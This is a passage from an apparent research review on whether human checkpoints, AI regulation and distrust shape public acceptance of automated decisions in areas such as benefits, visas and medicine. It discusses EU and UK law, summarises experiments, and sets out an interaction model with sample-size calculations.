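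The study appeared in June 2025, when few of the Act's duties applied. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot began only in August 2026, according to *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, a guide to the Act by the law firm Cooley. Participants were therefore reassured by a company's statement about a law that authorities could barely enforce yet. Such a statement can raise regulative legitimacy even when people are no better protected.

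### Objections that the law does not answer

People can also think less of a lawful use of AI because it seems abnormal, lazy or insincere. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann studied what happens when someone admits to using AI at work. They asked 94 Americans to imagine working for a warehouse company and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some participants saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and others saw only a loading symbol. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 in the ChatGPT group and 2.81 in the other, a gap of just under half a standard deviation.

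Participants who knew about ChatGPT also rated the director's methods as less typical and the director as less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann treat these ratings as signs of cognitive, pragmatic and moral legitimacy. In their account, people first notice that a practice is unusual and then question the person's effort and sincerity. Disclosure lowered all three ratings in the experiment and in a replication, but this does not establish the order, because the researchers measured the ratings without manipulating them separately.

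They had chosen the three ratings with the help of written interviews about a personnel manager who uses ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Of 130 people, 76 had concerns about this and explained them. When asked about moral legitimacy, for example, respondents mostly wrote about authenticity. But the question defined moral legitimacy as whether actions are "the right things to do and sincere", which invited answers about sincerity.

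None of the questions covered whether the manager or the director had obeyed the law. The study therefore shows that people object to AI for reasons other than regulation, but it does not show that regulation is unimportant. Harper's survey did include regulative legitimacy, but its results did not support the proposed paths either.

Trust fell in the experiment even though the director was also a human who answered for the letter. Concerns about effort and sincerity may depend on a person being involved, because people don't expect software to be committed to its job. A human checkpoint might compensate for weak regulation without removing these objections. Schilke and Reimann expect the penalty to shrink as AI becomes routine, since people would no longer find its use unusual.

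### When the law requires a person

Regulative legitimacy and human checkpoints are hard to study separately because some laws require human involvement. If an agency removes the official who signs refusals, it may also make the refusals unlawful. People who then reject the system could be objecting to the missing official, the illegality or both.

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as a refusal of benefits. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, as Finland's law on automated administrative decisions does. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a person can demand human intervention,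 give their view and contest the decision. Like a right of appeal, these rights don't require a human to approve the decision before it takes effect.

Nominal human review does not satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. Guidance from EU data protection authorities requires meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally decides. An official who signs every refusal without reading it may therefore do nothing to make the refusals lawful, even if applicants think the signature does.

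Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them, recognise problems, disregard an output and stop the system. The Act treats systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a benefits office could comply by having officials monitor the system and giving them the power to intervene. Simple software that follows rules written entirely by people may fall outside the Act.

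### Which duties apply in December 2026

| Law | Human involvement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Restricts significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement | Applies, while legislators negotiate changes |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Requires that people can oversee and stop high-risk systems | Does not apply yet |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Allows most automated decisions with safeguards, and restricts those that use sensitive data | Applies in place of the old Article 22 |

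In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the article would go from prohibiting automated decisions, with exceptions, to allowing them under certain conditions. Under the proposal, a company could count an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure.

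The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported on 22 October that the next step was three-way negotiations with the European Parliament and the Commission. In late November, a coalition of campaign groups was still appealing to legislators (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). Until legislators adopt a new law, the existing Article 22 applies.

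Article 14 of the AI Act was due to apply to benefits systems from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The dates were moved because the technical standards companies need to show conformity were not ready. Systems already in use before these dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that installs an AI system in December 2026 could therefore run it for more than three years before Article 14 applies.

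The UK has loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, with effect from February 2026. Organisations can now make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. Fully automating an ordinary loan decision may therefore be lawful, but doing the same for a disability claim requires explicit consent or a specific legal basis.

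These differences affect acceptance only if people know about them or make assumptions about the law. Many participants will not know what Article 22 allows, and some may assume that a decision made without an official is illegal. Researchers can address this by varying the official's involvement and the information about the law separately. Suppose that acceptance averages 6 out of 7 with an official and 4 without when the description does not mention the law. If the averages are 6 and 5 when both groups read that the law permits the procedure and a regulator audits it, then half of the original gap came from doubts about the procedure's legal status. To test the hypothesis, the researchers would also need to measure each participant's distrust and compare its raw coefficient across all four groups.

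## What a human checkpoint does to trust and uptake

Legislators require human review mainly to protect people from bad decisions. Review may also make people more willing to accept AI, and researchers have tested this in two ways. In some experiments, participants use an AI system and can change its output. In others, they read about an official, doctor or politician who can change it. Findings from the first kind may not apply to someone like a veteran with a disability claim, who depends on another person's power to intervene.

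### When users can change the output

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict American high school students' percentile ranks on a standardised maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and could rely on their own judgement or on a statistical model. The researchers told them the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and paid them more for accurate predictions.

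The first study had 288 participants in a university laboratory. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. 76% chose it when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% did when they could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions.

The second study, with 816 online workers, tested how much freedom people need. The share who chose to use the model was 47% when they could not change its predictions and 70% when they could. The amount of freedom hardly mattered, with 71% choosing the model when they could adjust predictions by either 10 or five percentiles and 68% when they could adjust them by only two. In a third study, people who had worked with an adjustable model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose an algorithm again, even after learning how well their predictions had done.

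Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, used the same task but had 292 participants choose between predictions from a statistical model and predictions from another person. More than half were students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. The researchers told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and picked predictions that differed by at most two percentiles. The prediction they received counted as their own for 108 participants, while the other 184 could change it as much as they liked before submitting it.

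Each participant chose a source four times, once before each block of five students. Those who had to delegate completely chose the model 66% of the time, although it was no more accurate than the person. Those who could make changes chose it 7 percentage points more often and were slightly more confident in the predictions they submitted (48 out of 100, compared with 41).

Dietvorst and colleagues found much larger differences, of 21 to 44 points, but they measured something else. In the Zurich experiment, participants who could adjust the model's predictions could also adjust the other person's, so the 7-point difference measures how much more the freedom to adjust helped the model than it helped the human. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also prefer another person's predictions when they can modify them. Much of the appeal of control may therefore not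 be specific to AI.

Even the 7-point difference is less certain than it looks. The reported p-value is .01, meaning that a difference this large would turn up about once in a hundred experiments if the freedom to adjust had no effect. Treating all 1,168 choices as independent gives roughly that value, but each participant made four of them, and the difference came largely from people who chose the model every time. The two groups also faced different rules. Participants who could make changes knew that they would get their preferred source only 60% of the time, while the others always got theirs.

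Letting participants adjust the model improved accuracy in one experiment and reduced it in the other. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment, accuracy improved because more participants used the model instead of their own, worse judgement. In the Zurich experiment, both sources were equally good, so choosing the model more often brought no gain, and participants' changes raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Letting people adjust an AI system can therefore improve results if they would otherwise ignore it, but worsen them if they would have used it anyway.

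### When someone else does the checking

In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich gave 572 members of an online panel a short text about how the EU sets its annual budget. In one version politicians decided, in another an AI system decided alone, and in the third the AI system proposed a budget and politicians passed it. The budget was the same in all three.

Respondents found the process fairer and more appropriate when politicians passed the AI system's proposal than when the AI decided alone, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They were also more willing to accept the budget, by 0.37 points. On both measures, politicians who used AI were rated about as well as politicians who didn't, so their approval seems to have offset the full disadvantage of letting AI decide alone. The effects are small, however. The difference in acceptance corresponds to a correlation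 of .15, so human approval explains about 2% of the variation in people's answers.

Approval by politicians helped less with democratic participation. Respondents thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided without AI, less when politicians approved an AI proposal, and least when AI decided alone. Approval also did not clearly change whether people expected the budget to achieve its goals, such as protecting the environment. The average rating was 3.29 with approval and 3.15 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

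Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo ran an online experiment on nursing care, published as *The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"*. People trusted AI more when they read that humans still took part in the decision. Aoki varied this assurance, and participants could not find out whether the humans did any checking.

*Trust in artificial intelligence* (Orbán and Stefkovics, 2025) reports a larger experiment from Hungary, in which 2,100 people read about hypothetical decisions on medical diagnoses, hiring, transport and financial investments. One randomly chosen group read about decisions with human involvement, and the other read about automated decisions. People trusted the decisions with human involvement more, except for investments. The difference was smaller among people who understood AI well, worried little about privacy or had an open personality.

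This experiment had only two groups, so it is weaker evidence about checkpoints than its size suggests. It cannot show whether people wanted a human to check the AI or to replace it. The researchers also describe the automated decisions both as supported by AI and as made by it, which are different arrangements. A clean test of a checkpoint needs one group in which AI decides alone and another in which a human reviews the same AI's decision, as in the EU budget experiment.

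In *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Creating Clinical Research*, Edwards, Entwisle and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,010 patients in the United States and Europe about how much they would trust documents about clinical trials, such as summaries of results. Only 12.3% would have "a lot" of trust in a document that AI wrote without human review, compared with 33.4% if a human reviewed the AI's work and 39.1% if humans wrote the document without AI. Human review therefore closed about four-fifths of the gap between unreviewed AI documents and human-written ones.

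That gap may be too large, because the same patients rated all three arrangements. After rating unreviewed AI, they may have guessed what the next question was about and felt obliged to score human review higher. In the EU budget experiment, each person read only one version, so they couldn't make this comparison. The patients' trust in AI also varied with their trust in the organisations using it. Among those with a lot of trust in drug companies and academic institutions, 26.1% would have a lot of trust in unreviewed AI documents, compared with 3.3% of those with little or no trust in them.

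### When a human adds little

Asking about human involvement on its own can make it look more important than it is. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, avoided this with a conjoint experiment. They showed 2,143 people in the UK pairs of systems for processing work visas or parking permits and asked which they preferred. The systems varied randomly and independently in accuracy, cost, transparency, degree of human involvement and whether they allowed appeals, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each feature separately.

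The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the chance that people chose a system. In one parking scheme, officials had little discretion because permits depended on where people lived. In the other, officials had wide discretion to judge applicants' needs and caring responsibilities.

| Change to the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, wide discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
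| Humans make 75% of the decision, not 0% | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| The algorithm is right 99% of the time, not 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Applicants cannot appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |

Human involvement had a clear effect only for visas. Even there, it mattered less than half as much as the right to appeal and less than a quarter as much as accuracy. It raised perceived fairness slightly for visas and did not clearly change it for parking.

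When officials had wide discretion over parking permits, people seemed to prefer that humans make 25% of the decision rather than 50% or 75%, though the differences are too uncertain to establish this. A human checkpoint can reassure people only if they think well of the person checking, which may explain such a preference. An official who judges how much help someone needs could be kind, careless or prejudiced, and an applicant may prefer a rule that treats everyone alike.

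Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI When Clinicians Still Involved* reports a similar ranking in medicine. Participants compared pairs of imaginary diagnostic visits that used AI and chose one from each. They were 18.4% more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present, but the AI's performance mattered more. Oversight by a federal agency or an institution, which the researchers varied separately, also affected their choices.

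The small effects in both studies are limited evidence against human checkpoints, because participants saw exact accuracy figures or comparisons with specialists, which people rarely get in real life. A veteran who does not know how often the claims software makes mistakes may give more weight to the official's signature, because it is the only sign of quality in the letter.

Attitudes to human checking have also changed over time. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and another 1,488 in mid-2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. They asked respondents the best way to make seven kinds of decision, including diagnosing patients, granting loans and releasing prisoners. The table gives the average across all seven.

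| Preferred arrangement | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, but a human always checks | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human decides with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human decides without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |

Few people wanted AI to decide alone in either year. The clearest changes were a fall in support for AI decisions checked by a human and a rise in support for decisions made without AI. People who became more sceptical of AI apparently wanted it kept out of the decision rather than supervised. That would be a problem for any agency that hopes to win over sceptics by adding a human reviewer.

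The survey cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change, because other things happened in those 17 months and different people answered each time. The second round is also more than three years old, and people have since gained much more experience with AI, including AI agents. Still, the results suggest that researchers should not assume a human checkpoint has a fixed effect on acceptance.

### Control, error correction or someone to appeal to

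A human checkpoint could raise acceptance for several reasons. People may like having a say, whether or not it improves the result. They may expect a human to catch the AI's mistakes. Or they may want someone they can reach, who will listen to their circumstances and can reverse a decision. If people want a say, a benefits office could let applicants correct a draft decision. If they want errors caught, the office needs reviewers who are good at finding them. If they want someone to appeal to, a good appeals desk might work as well as having a person approve every decision.

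Dietvorst and colleagues' second study is the best evidence for a sense of control. A two-percentile limit on adjustments should have been almost useless to someone who wanted to correct the model's errors. Even if every adjustment had gone in the right direction, the average error could have fallen only from 17.5 to 15.5 percentiles. The bonus fell with every five percentiles of error, so either average would have earned a participant the same 20 cents. Yet the model was about as popular with this limit as with a limit of 10 percentiles.

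Participants may not have worked this out. Each saw only one limit, and people often judge an amount poorly when they have nothing to compare it with. A limit of two percentiles might have looked much less attractive next to a limit of 10. But those who could change predictions by up to two percentiles changed them by only 1.3 on average, so the restriction does not seem to have frustrated them.

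A sense of personal control cannot explain why people prefer to have an official or politician check the AI, because such a check gives them no control. At most, they may feel that humans as a group are still in charge. Kela lets students have its proposed decisions reviewed before they become final, which is closer to what Dietvorst and colleagues tested.

The permit experiment varied accuracy, appeals and human involvement independently, so it can test whether people value officials for catching mistakes or as someone to turn to. In the first case, human involvement should matter more when the algorithm is right 80% of the time than when it is right 99% of the time. In the second, it should matter more when people have no right of appeal. Horvath and colleagues found little sign of either pattern. For visas, having humans make 75% of the decision reduced the advantage of the most accurate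 algorithm by 2 points and the disadvantage of having no appeal by 3 points, but both reductions could be due to chance.

These results do not rule out either explanation. The overall effect of human involvement was only 1 to 4 points, and the margin of error on the combined effects was about as large. The study could have clearly detected a change in the benefit of human involvement only if the benefit had disappeared or doubled when accuracy or appeal rights changed. A similar study would need many more participants to detect a modest difference.

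Other evidence suggests that error correction is not the only reason people want a human checkpoint. About two-thirds of the patients Edwards and colleagues surveyed agreed that AI "always produces accurate and appropriate text and images", and more than half thought it would reduce errors in data. Yet 95% said that human involvement in trial documents was important. Some may have agreed with whatever the survey put to them, and others may worry about rare but serious mistakes. Still, many people seem to want a human involved even when they expect the AI to do well. In the EU budget experiment, approval by politicians also made the decision more acceptable without clearly raising expectations of its results.

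A better experiment could use the benefits office and separately vary features that usually come together. Only some applicants could correct the facts in a draft refusal. An official would review some refusals before they went out, and the description would specify how many mistakes such reviews catch. Some letters would give the name and telephone number of an official who could change the decision later.

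If people mainly want control, the chance to correct the draft should raise acceptance most, and an official's review should add little. If they want errors caught, a review that finds 80% of mistakes should raise acceptance much more than one that finds 5%. If they want someone to appeal to, the telephone number should raise acceptance and make the earlier review less important. An experiment that only compares "AI decides" with "an official decides with AI" cannot distinguish these motives, because the official might satisfy all three.

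### When the reviewer seldom intervenes

Reviewers may not give the protection that people expect. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, for example by failing to correct its mistakes. An official who usually finds the software convincing has little reason to look closely at the next case, so the checkpoint can become nominal.

In both prediction experiments, participants deferred somewhat to the source they saw. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, people who saw the model's prediction before making their own were free to ignore it, but they differed from it by 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for people who didn't see it. The researchers suggest that seeing a prediction anchors people's judgement. The anchor helped here because the model predicted better than the participants did.

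Sele and Chugunova compared how much people defer to predictions from an AI model and from humans. Participants were equally likely to adjust either source's predictions, but their adjustments to the model's were nearly one percentile smaller. Because the two sources made almost identical predictions, the difference must come mainly from what participants thought of the source.

More worryingly, participants corrected large errors no more often than other predictions, although catching large errors is a reviewer's most important job. Sele and Chugunova defined large errors as the worst quarter of predictions, which were at least 26 percentiles from the student's true result. Participants adjusted 60% of these predictions and 64% of the others. Their adjustments to large errors were also smaller, at 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3. The researchers conclude that human monitors fail as an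 "emergency brake".

Participants may have missed the large errors because they lacked information, not because they deferred to the model. They had the same nine facts as the model, never learned the true results and had no special knowledge of American schools. Predictions were far off when a student did surprisingly well or badly for their background, and the profile might have contained no sign of this. In that case, participants would have missed the large errors even if they had examined every case carefully. An official who can phone a veteran or request a missing medical record has a better chance of catching such errors, if there is time to do so.

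The Zurich participants also intervened often. They changed 63% of the predictions they received, and their changes made the results slightly worse on average. How often reviewers intervene is therefore a poor measure of whether a checkpoint works. A manager who looked only at the number of changes might rate a reviewer who changes many decisions at random above one who changes none, even though the first does more harm.

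Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, argue that human oversight could raise trust in AI even where it is ineffective. The experiments make this plausible because participants responded to descriptions of human involvement without evidence that it improved anything. Aoki's participants read an assurance, the patients imagined a review, and the respondents in the EU study read that politicians had passed the budget.

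An applicant who trusts an official's signature can greatly underestimate the risk of a wrongful refusal. In the earlier example of expected losses, officials who caught four in five mistakes cut that risk from 10% to 2%. If they catch only one in twenty, the risk is 9.5%, nearly five times as high as the applicant believes. The signature could then do harm by leading the applicant to accept the decision without appealing. The official may also take the blame if the mistake is discovered.

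The permit experiment included something close to a nominal checkpoint. Even at the lowest level of human involvement, where the algorithm made 100% of the decision, the description included the words "an administrator processes the application". People liked this system almost as much as one in which humans made 75% of the decision. An administrator with no influence may be enough to reassure people, or people may not care much whether there is an administrator. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because every system in it had an administrator.

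People may also imagine that a human is involved when none is mentioned. When Starke and Lünich asked about the role of politicians in the budget decision, respondents who had read that AI decided alone still rated that role 2.6 on average on a five-point scale. They may have assumed that politicians had set the goals or could step in if something went wrong. If readers of "AI only" descriptions often assume this, experiments will understate what people would lose if no human were really involved.

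In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Laux proposes to remedy weak oversight by constraining the overseers of AI as democracies constrain people in power. Democracies limit these people's terms, divide their powers and let courts review what they do, rather than simply trusting them. AI overseers would likewise have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods and share important decisions with others, and outsiders would be able to see and challenge their work. The rules are meant to limit the damage when overseers are incompetent or have bad incentives.

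The benefits office could require officials to give a reason for approving a refusal as well as for changing one. A second official could review a random sample without seeing the first official's conclusion, which would reduce the risk that both defer to the same draft. Managers could also add a few refusals with known mistakes to the queue and count how many the officials catch. Unlike the number of changes, this count would measure the quality of the review directly.

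People may trust oversight for no good reason. The proposal would give them one, but it does not guarantee that they will trust oversight more. Publishing the results of such tests could reassure applicants if officials catch most mistakes, but an agency that finds its officials catch very few would have an incentive to withhold the results. Explaining that officials need supervision might also make people suspicious of a signature they had never thought to question. A second reviewer does not help much if both reviewers are short of time or lack the same information.

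None of the experiments described here told people how often a reviewer changes the AI's decisions and then measured their trust again, so the main claim about nominal checkpoints is untested. If people accept a decision just as readily after learning that officials almost never intervene, the presence of a human matters more to them than what the human does. If their acceptance falls to the level of people who read about an AI acting alone, the checkpoint had reassured them only because they thought it worked.

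Such an experiment would have to distinguish a careless official from one reviewing software that is rarely wrong, since either might change only 10 refusals in 1,000. Researchers could do this by adding the result of an independent audit. If the audit finds that 12 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong and the official corrected 10 of them, the official is doing well. If 200 were wrong, the same 10 corrections mean the checkpoint is nearly worthless.

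Participants would also need to understand what the reviewer does with the AI's output. Schaffernak and colleagues (2026), who studied patients' reactions to doctors with AI support, found that people's perceptions of how a doctor uses the AI matter. A doctor who examines the patient and then consults the AI may seem different from one who reads out its diagnosis, even if both agree with it equally often. Researchers could test this in the benefits office by telling some applicants that the official reads the file before seeing the draft and others that the official reads only the draft, while keeping the number of corrections and the audit results the same.

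## Whether a human checkpoint weakens the influence of distrust and legitimacy

On average, a human checkpoint tends to make AI somewhat more acceptable. The narrower hypothesis is that a checkpoint increases acceptance most among people who distrust the AI or doubt that enforceable rules govern it. To test this, researchers have to look for an interaction, meaning that the checkpoint's effect depends on how much people distrust the AI or doubt the rules. Few have done so, and several of the relevant studies were too small to detect one.

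### The hypothesis as an equation

The whole hypothesis fits into one equation:

*A* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*D* + *b*₂*R* + *b*₃*H* + *b*₄*DH* + *b*₅*RH* + error

*A* is a person's acceptance of the system, *D* is their distrust of it, and *R* is how strongly they believe it conforms to enforced rules (its regulative legitimacy). *H* is 1 if there is a human checkpoint and 0 if there isn't. The error term covers everything else that affects acceptance.

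Without a checkpoint, every term containing *H* is zero, so each extra point of distrust changes acceptance by *b*₁. With a checkpoint, it changes acceptance by *b*₁ + *b*₄. The hypothesis predicts that distrust lowers acceptance (negative *b*₁), that belief in the rules raises it (positive *b*₂), and that both effects are weaker when a person can step in (positive *b*₄ and negative *b*₅).

In an invented example, *b*₁ is −0.45, *b*₄ is +0.35, and two benefit applicants differ by four points in distrust but are otherwise alike. The more distrustful applicant's acceptance is 4 × 0.45 = 1.8 points lower without a checkpoint and 4 × (0.45 − 0.35) = 0.4 points lower with one. If *b*₂ is 0.30 and *b*₅ is −0.20, scoring four points higher on belief in the rules raises acceptance by 1.2 points without a checkpoint and by 0.4 points with one.

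By the same numbers, the checkpoint raises the distrustful applicant's acceptance by 1.4 points more than the trusting applicant's. Researchers can therefore test the hypothesis by checking whether acceptance rises most among distrustful people when an official joins the process.

If an official's signature merely raises everyone's acceptance by one point, *b*₃ is 1, *b*₄ and *b*₅ are zero, and the hypothesis fails.

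Saying that the checkpoint "suppresses" the influence of distrust could be misleading, because in statistics a suppressor is a variable that makes another predictor look stronger when researchers add it to a model. For example, some people may give gloomy answers to every question about distrust, whatever they think of AI, and this gloominess may have no bearing on acceptance. A model that includes a measure of gloominess can remove it from the distrust scores, and the coefficient for distrust then grows. Under the hypothesis, a checkpoint does the opposite and weakens the influence of distrust.

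A positive *b*₄ can also result from the upper limit of the rating scale. Suppose an official's signature adds two points to everyone's acceptance, but the scale ends at 7. A distrustful applicant goes from 4 to 6, while a trusting one who starts at 6 can only reach 7. The measured gap between them shrinks from two points to one, even though the signature raised their actual acceptance equally.

### What Harper's null result can and cannot mean

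Harper's original model treated trust and distrust as mediators, through which legitimacy would influence people's willingness to advocate generative AI. For example, someone who believes that a chatbot is lawful may distrust it less and therefore recommend it more. Harper expected the strength of these paths to depend on how risky the scenario was, but revised the model after the survey data did not support it.

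The hypothesis might explain why distrust did not matter in the dissertation. People who use generative AI usually read its draft before they send it, so they act as their own checkpoint and can throw away a bad answer. But the dissertation's abstract doesn't give this explanation, and a survey in which everyone has a checkpoint could not confirm it, because it can estimate only the sum *b*₁ + *b*₄. That sum would be zero if distrust lowered acceptance by 0.45 points for each point of distrust and the checkpoint completely cancelled the effect. It would also be zero if both numbers were zero and distrust had no effect with or without a checkpoint.

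Overlap between predictors is one of several ordinary problems that can produce the same null result. People who think a system is lawful often think it is useful and right as well, so researchers struggle to attribute an effect to any one kind of legitimacy. If two predictors have a correlation of .7, researchers need almost twice as many people to estimate each coefficient as precisely as they could if the predictors were unrelated. At .9, they need about five times as many. Trust and distrust probably overlap too, since Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of −.70 between them.

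Another problem is that if nearly everyone in a survey distrusts AI about equally, researchers have few trusting people to compare with the distrustful ones. Halving the standard deviation of distrust quadruples the number of people they need to estimate its effect with the same precision.

Low stakes can also make distrust irrelevant, since someone who distrusts a chatbot may still let it draft a party invitation. Harper's high-risk scenarios should have guarded against this, although an imagined risk may not worry people much. Finally, the sample may be too small to detect an effect, especially one that runs through a mediator. If legitimacy predicts trust with a coefficient of .3 and trust predicts advocacy with another .3, the effect of legitimacy through trust is only .09.

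| Why distrust and legitimacy might show no effect | What should make the effect appear |
|---|---|
| A checkpoint cancels it | Removing the checkpoint and changing nothing else |
| The predictors overlap | Measuring fewer attitudes, or separating them better |
| People differ too little | Recruiting people with a wider range of views |
| The stakes are low | Raising the stakes, even with the checkpoint in place |
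| The sample is too small | Surveying more people |

Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, asked 923 people in German-speaking Switzerland how far AI should be involved in 17 tasks, on a slider from entirely human to entirely AI. The average answer was 62% AI for weather forecasts, 33% for medical diagnoses and 22% for court judgments. People who trusted AI more wanted more of it, but distrust made no clear difference. A small sample doesn't explain this result well, and neither does overlap between trust and distrust, because the researchers used a method that keeps the two scores largely separate.

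This doesn't fit the hypothesis well, because if distrustful people value human involvement more, they should have moved the slider towards the human. But the distrust score was based on only two statements, that AI can intentionally do bad things and that it can intentionally give wrong advice. Someone can agree that AI is capable of both without expecting either to happen. Michel and Siegrist suggest that people judge AI more by its competence than by its intentions. The slider also didn't specify whether the human would approve the AI's work or do a separate part of the task.

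The Swiss results fit the route that Harper proposed for regulation. One scale measured trust in AI providers and in the authorities that regulate AI and punish its misuse. People who scored higher on it trusted AI more, and people who trusted AI more wanted more AI involvement. The scale had no clear direct link with preferred involvement in either group of tasks. Harper's null result may therefore reflect the particular measures, scenarios or sample. But the Swiss survey questioned people only once, so the order of causes is an assumption there too.

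### How many people a test needs

Interactions are hard to detect because researchers must estimate the effect of distrust twice, each time with half of the participants, and then compare two uncertain numbers. When the two groups are equal in size and both distrust and acceptance are measured in standard deviations, the standard error of *b*₄ (how much the estimate typically differs from the true value by chance) is roughly 2/√*N*, where *N* is the total number of participants.

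By convention, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. This requires a true effect about 2.8 times its standard error, so:

*N* = 4 × (2.8 ÷ *b*₄)²

| True size of *b*₄ | People needed |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | about 350 |
| 0.20 | about 780 |
| 0.15 | about 1,400 |
| 0.10 | about 3,100 |

If the coefficient for distrust is −0.30 without a checkpoint and −0.15 with one, the checkpoint has halved the influence of distrust. Researchers would still need about 1,400 people to detect this interaction of 0.15 reliably, but only about 350 to detect a coefficient of 0.15 for distrust across the whole sample. In Du's survey of OpenClaw users, distrust had a coefficient of −0.22. If a checkpoint halved an effect of that size, a study would need about 2,600 people to detect the difference.

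These figures assume that distrust, belief in the rules and the checkpoint explain little of the variation in acceptance. If they explained 20% of it, about 1,100 people would be enough to detect an interaction of 0.15. Imperfect questionnaires raise the number needed, to about 1,750 if a fifth of the variation in distrust scores is noise.

Random assignment also gives the two groups about the same spread of distrust, so researchers can compare the groups' standardised coefficients more safely than those for real claimants at two different agencies.

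### When people distrust the person who checks

Distrust could also have the opposite effect, depending on whom a person distrusts, because a checkpoint reassures people only if they think well of the person checking.

Call distrust of the person who checks *P*, and measure both *D* and *P* in points above or below the average. In an invented example, a checkpoint changes acceptance by:

0.3 + 0.35*D* − 0.35*P*

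An average applicant gains 0.3 points from the checkpoint. An applicant who scores two points above average in distrust of the software, and has average views of officials, gains 1.0 point. An applicant who scores two points above average in distrust of officials, and has average views of the software, loses 0.4 points. Someone who scores two points above average on both gains 0.3 points, the same as the average applicant.

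People who distrust a benefits department may well distrust both its software and its officials. Suppose that *P* rises by 0.6 points with each extra point of *D*. A study that measured only distrust of the software would estimate *b*₄ at 0.35 − 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.14, less than half its true size. Researchers might then wrongly conclude that a checkpoint barely changes the influence of distrust.

An experiment on traffic policing comes closest to isolating distrust of the human. Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, built on the theory that people view public services more favourably when officials share their background. They had 116 Black and 278 white respondents read an invented news story about a town choosing between a police officer and a red-light camera for a troublesome junction. Everyone read the same story, but the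 accompanying photograph showed either two Black officers or two white ones.

Among Black respondents, 43% preferred the camera when the officers were Black and 59% when they were white, according to Université Laval's summary of the study, *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*. With so few Black respondents, the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to more than 30 points. Black respondents who saw white officers were also more likely to rank the chance of being searched, a risk the camera doesn't pose, among the two most important considerations in judging fairness (36%, against 16% of those who saw Black officers). The officers' race made no clear difference to white respondents.

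Because the photographs were randomly assigned, differences in what people already thought of the police cannot easily explain the result. This is a considerable advantage over surveys, which can only measure the distrust people already have. However, the camera replaced the officer, so the experiment did not test a human checkpoint. In such a test, an officer would review the camera's pictures and could cancel a ticket before it was sent.

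Rutgers' *Can a racial justice frame help overcome opposition to automated traffic enforcement?* describes a related experiment with a representative sample of the US public. Presenting traffic cameras as a way to reduce racial bias in personal encounters with the police multiplied the odds of support by 1.88. If half of people supported cameras initially, this would raise the share to about 65%, with a plausible range from 53% to 76%. The argument for cameras here is that they remove an officer's discretion.

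Distrust of officials does not always lead people to prefer AI, though. Gaozhao and Wright (2022), in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, had Americans choose who would check the quality of welfare applications. The options were AI systems and officials of varying race, gender and training. Black participants preferred a Black official to AI, but had no clear preference between AI and the other officials when no Black official was available. Participants overall expected AI to be more efficient than officials but worse at applying equity. A welfare office might also provoke less fear than a police stop, so people may have less reason to avoid the human there.

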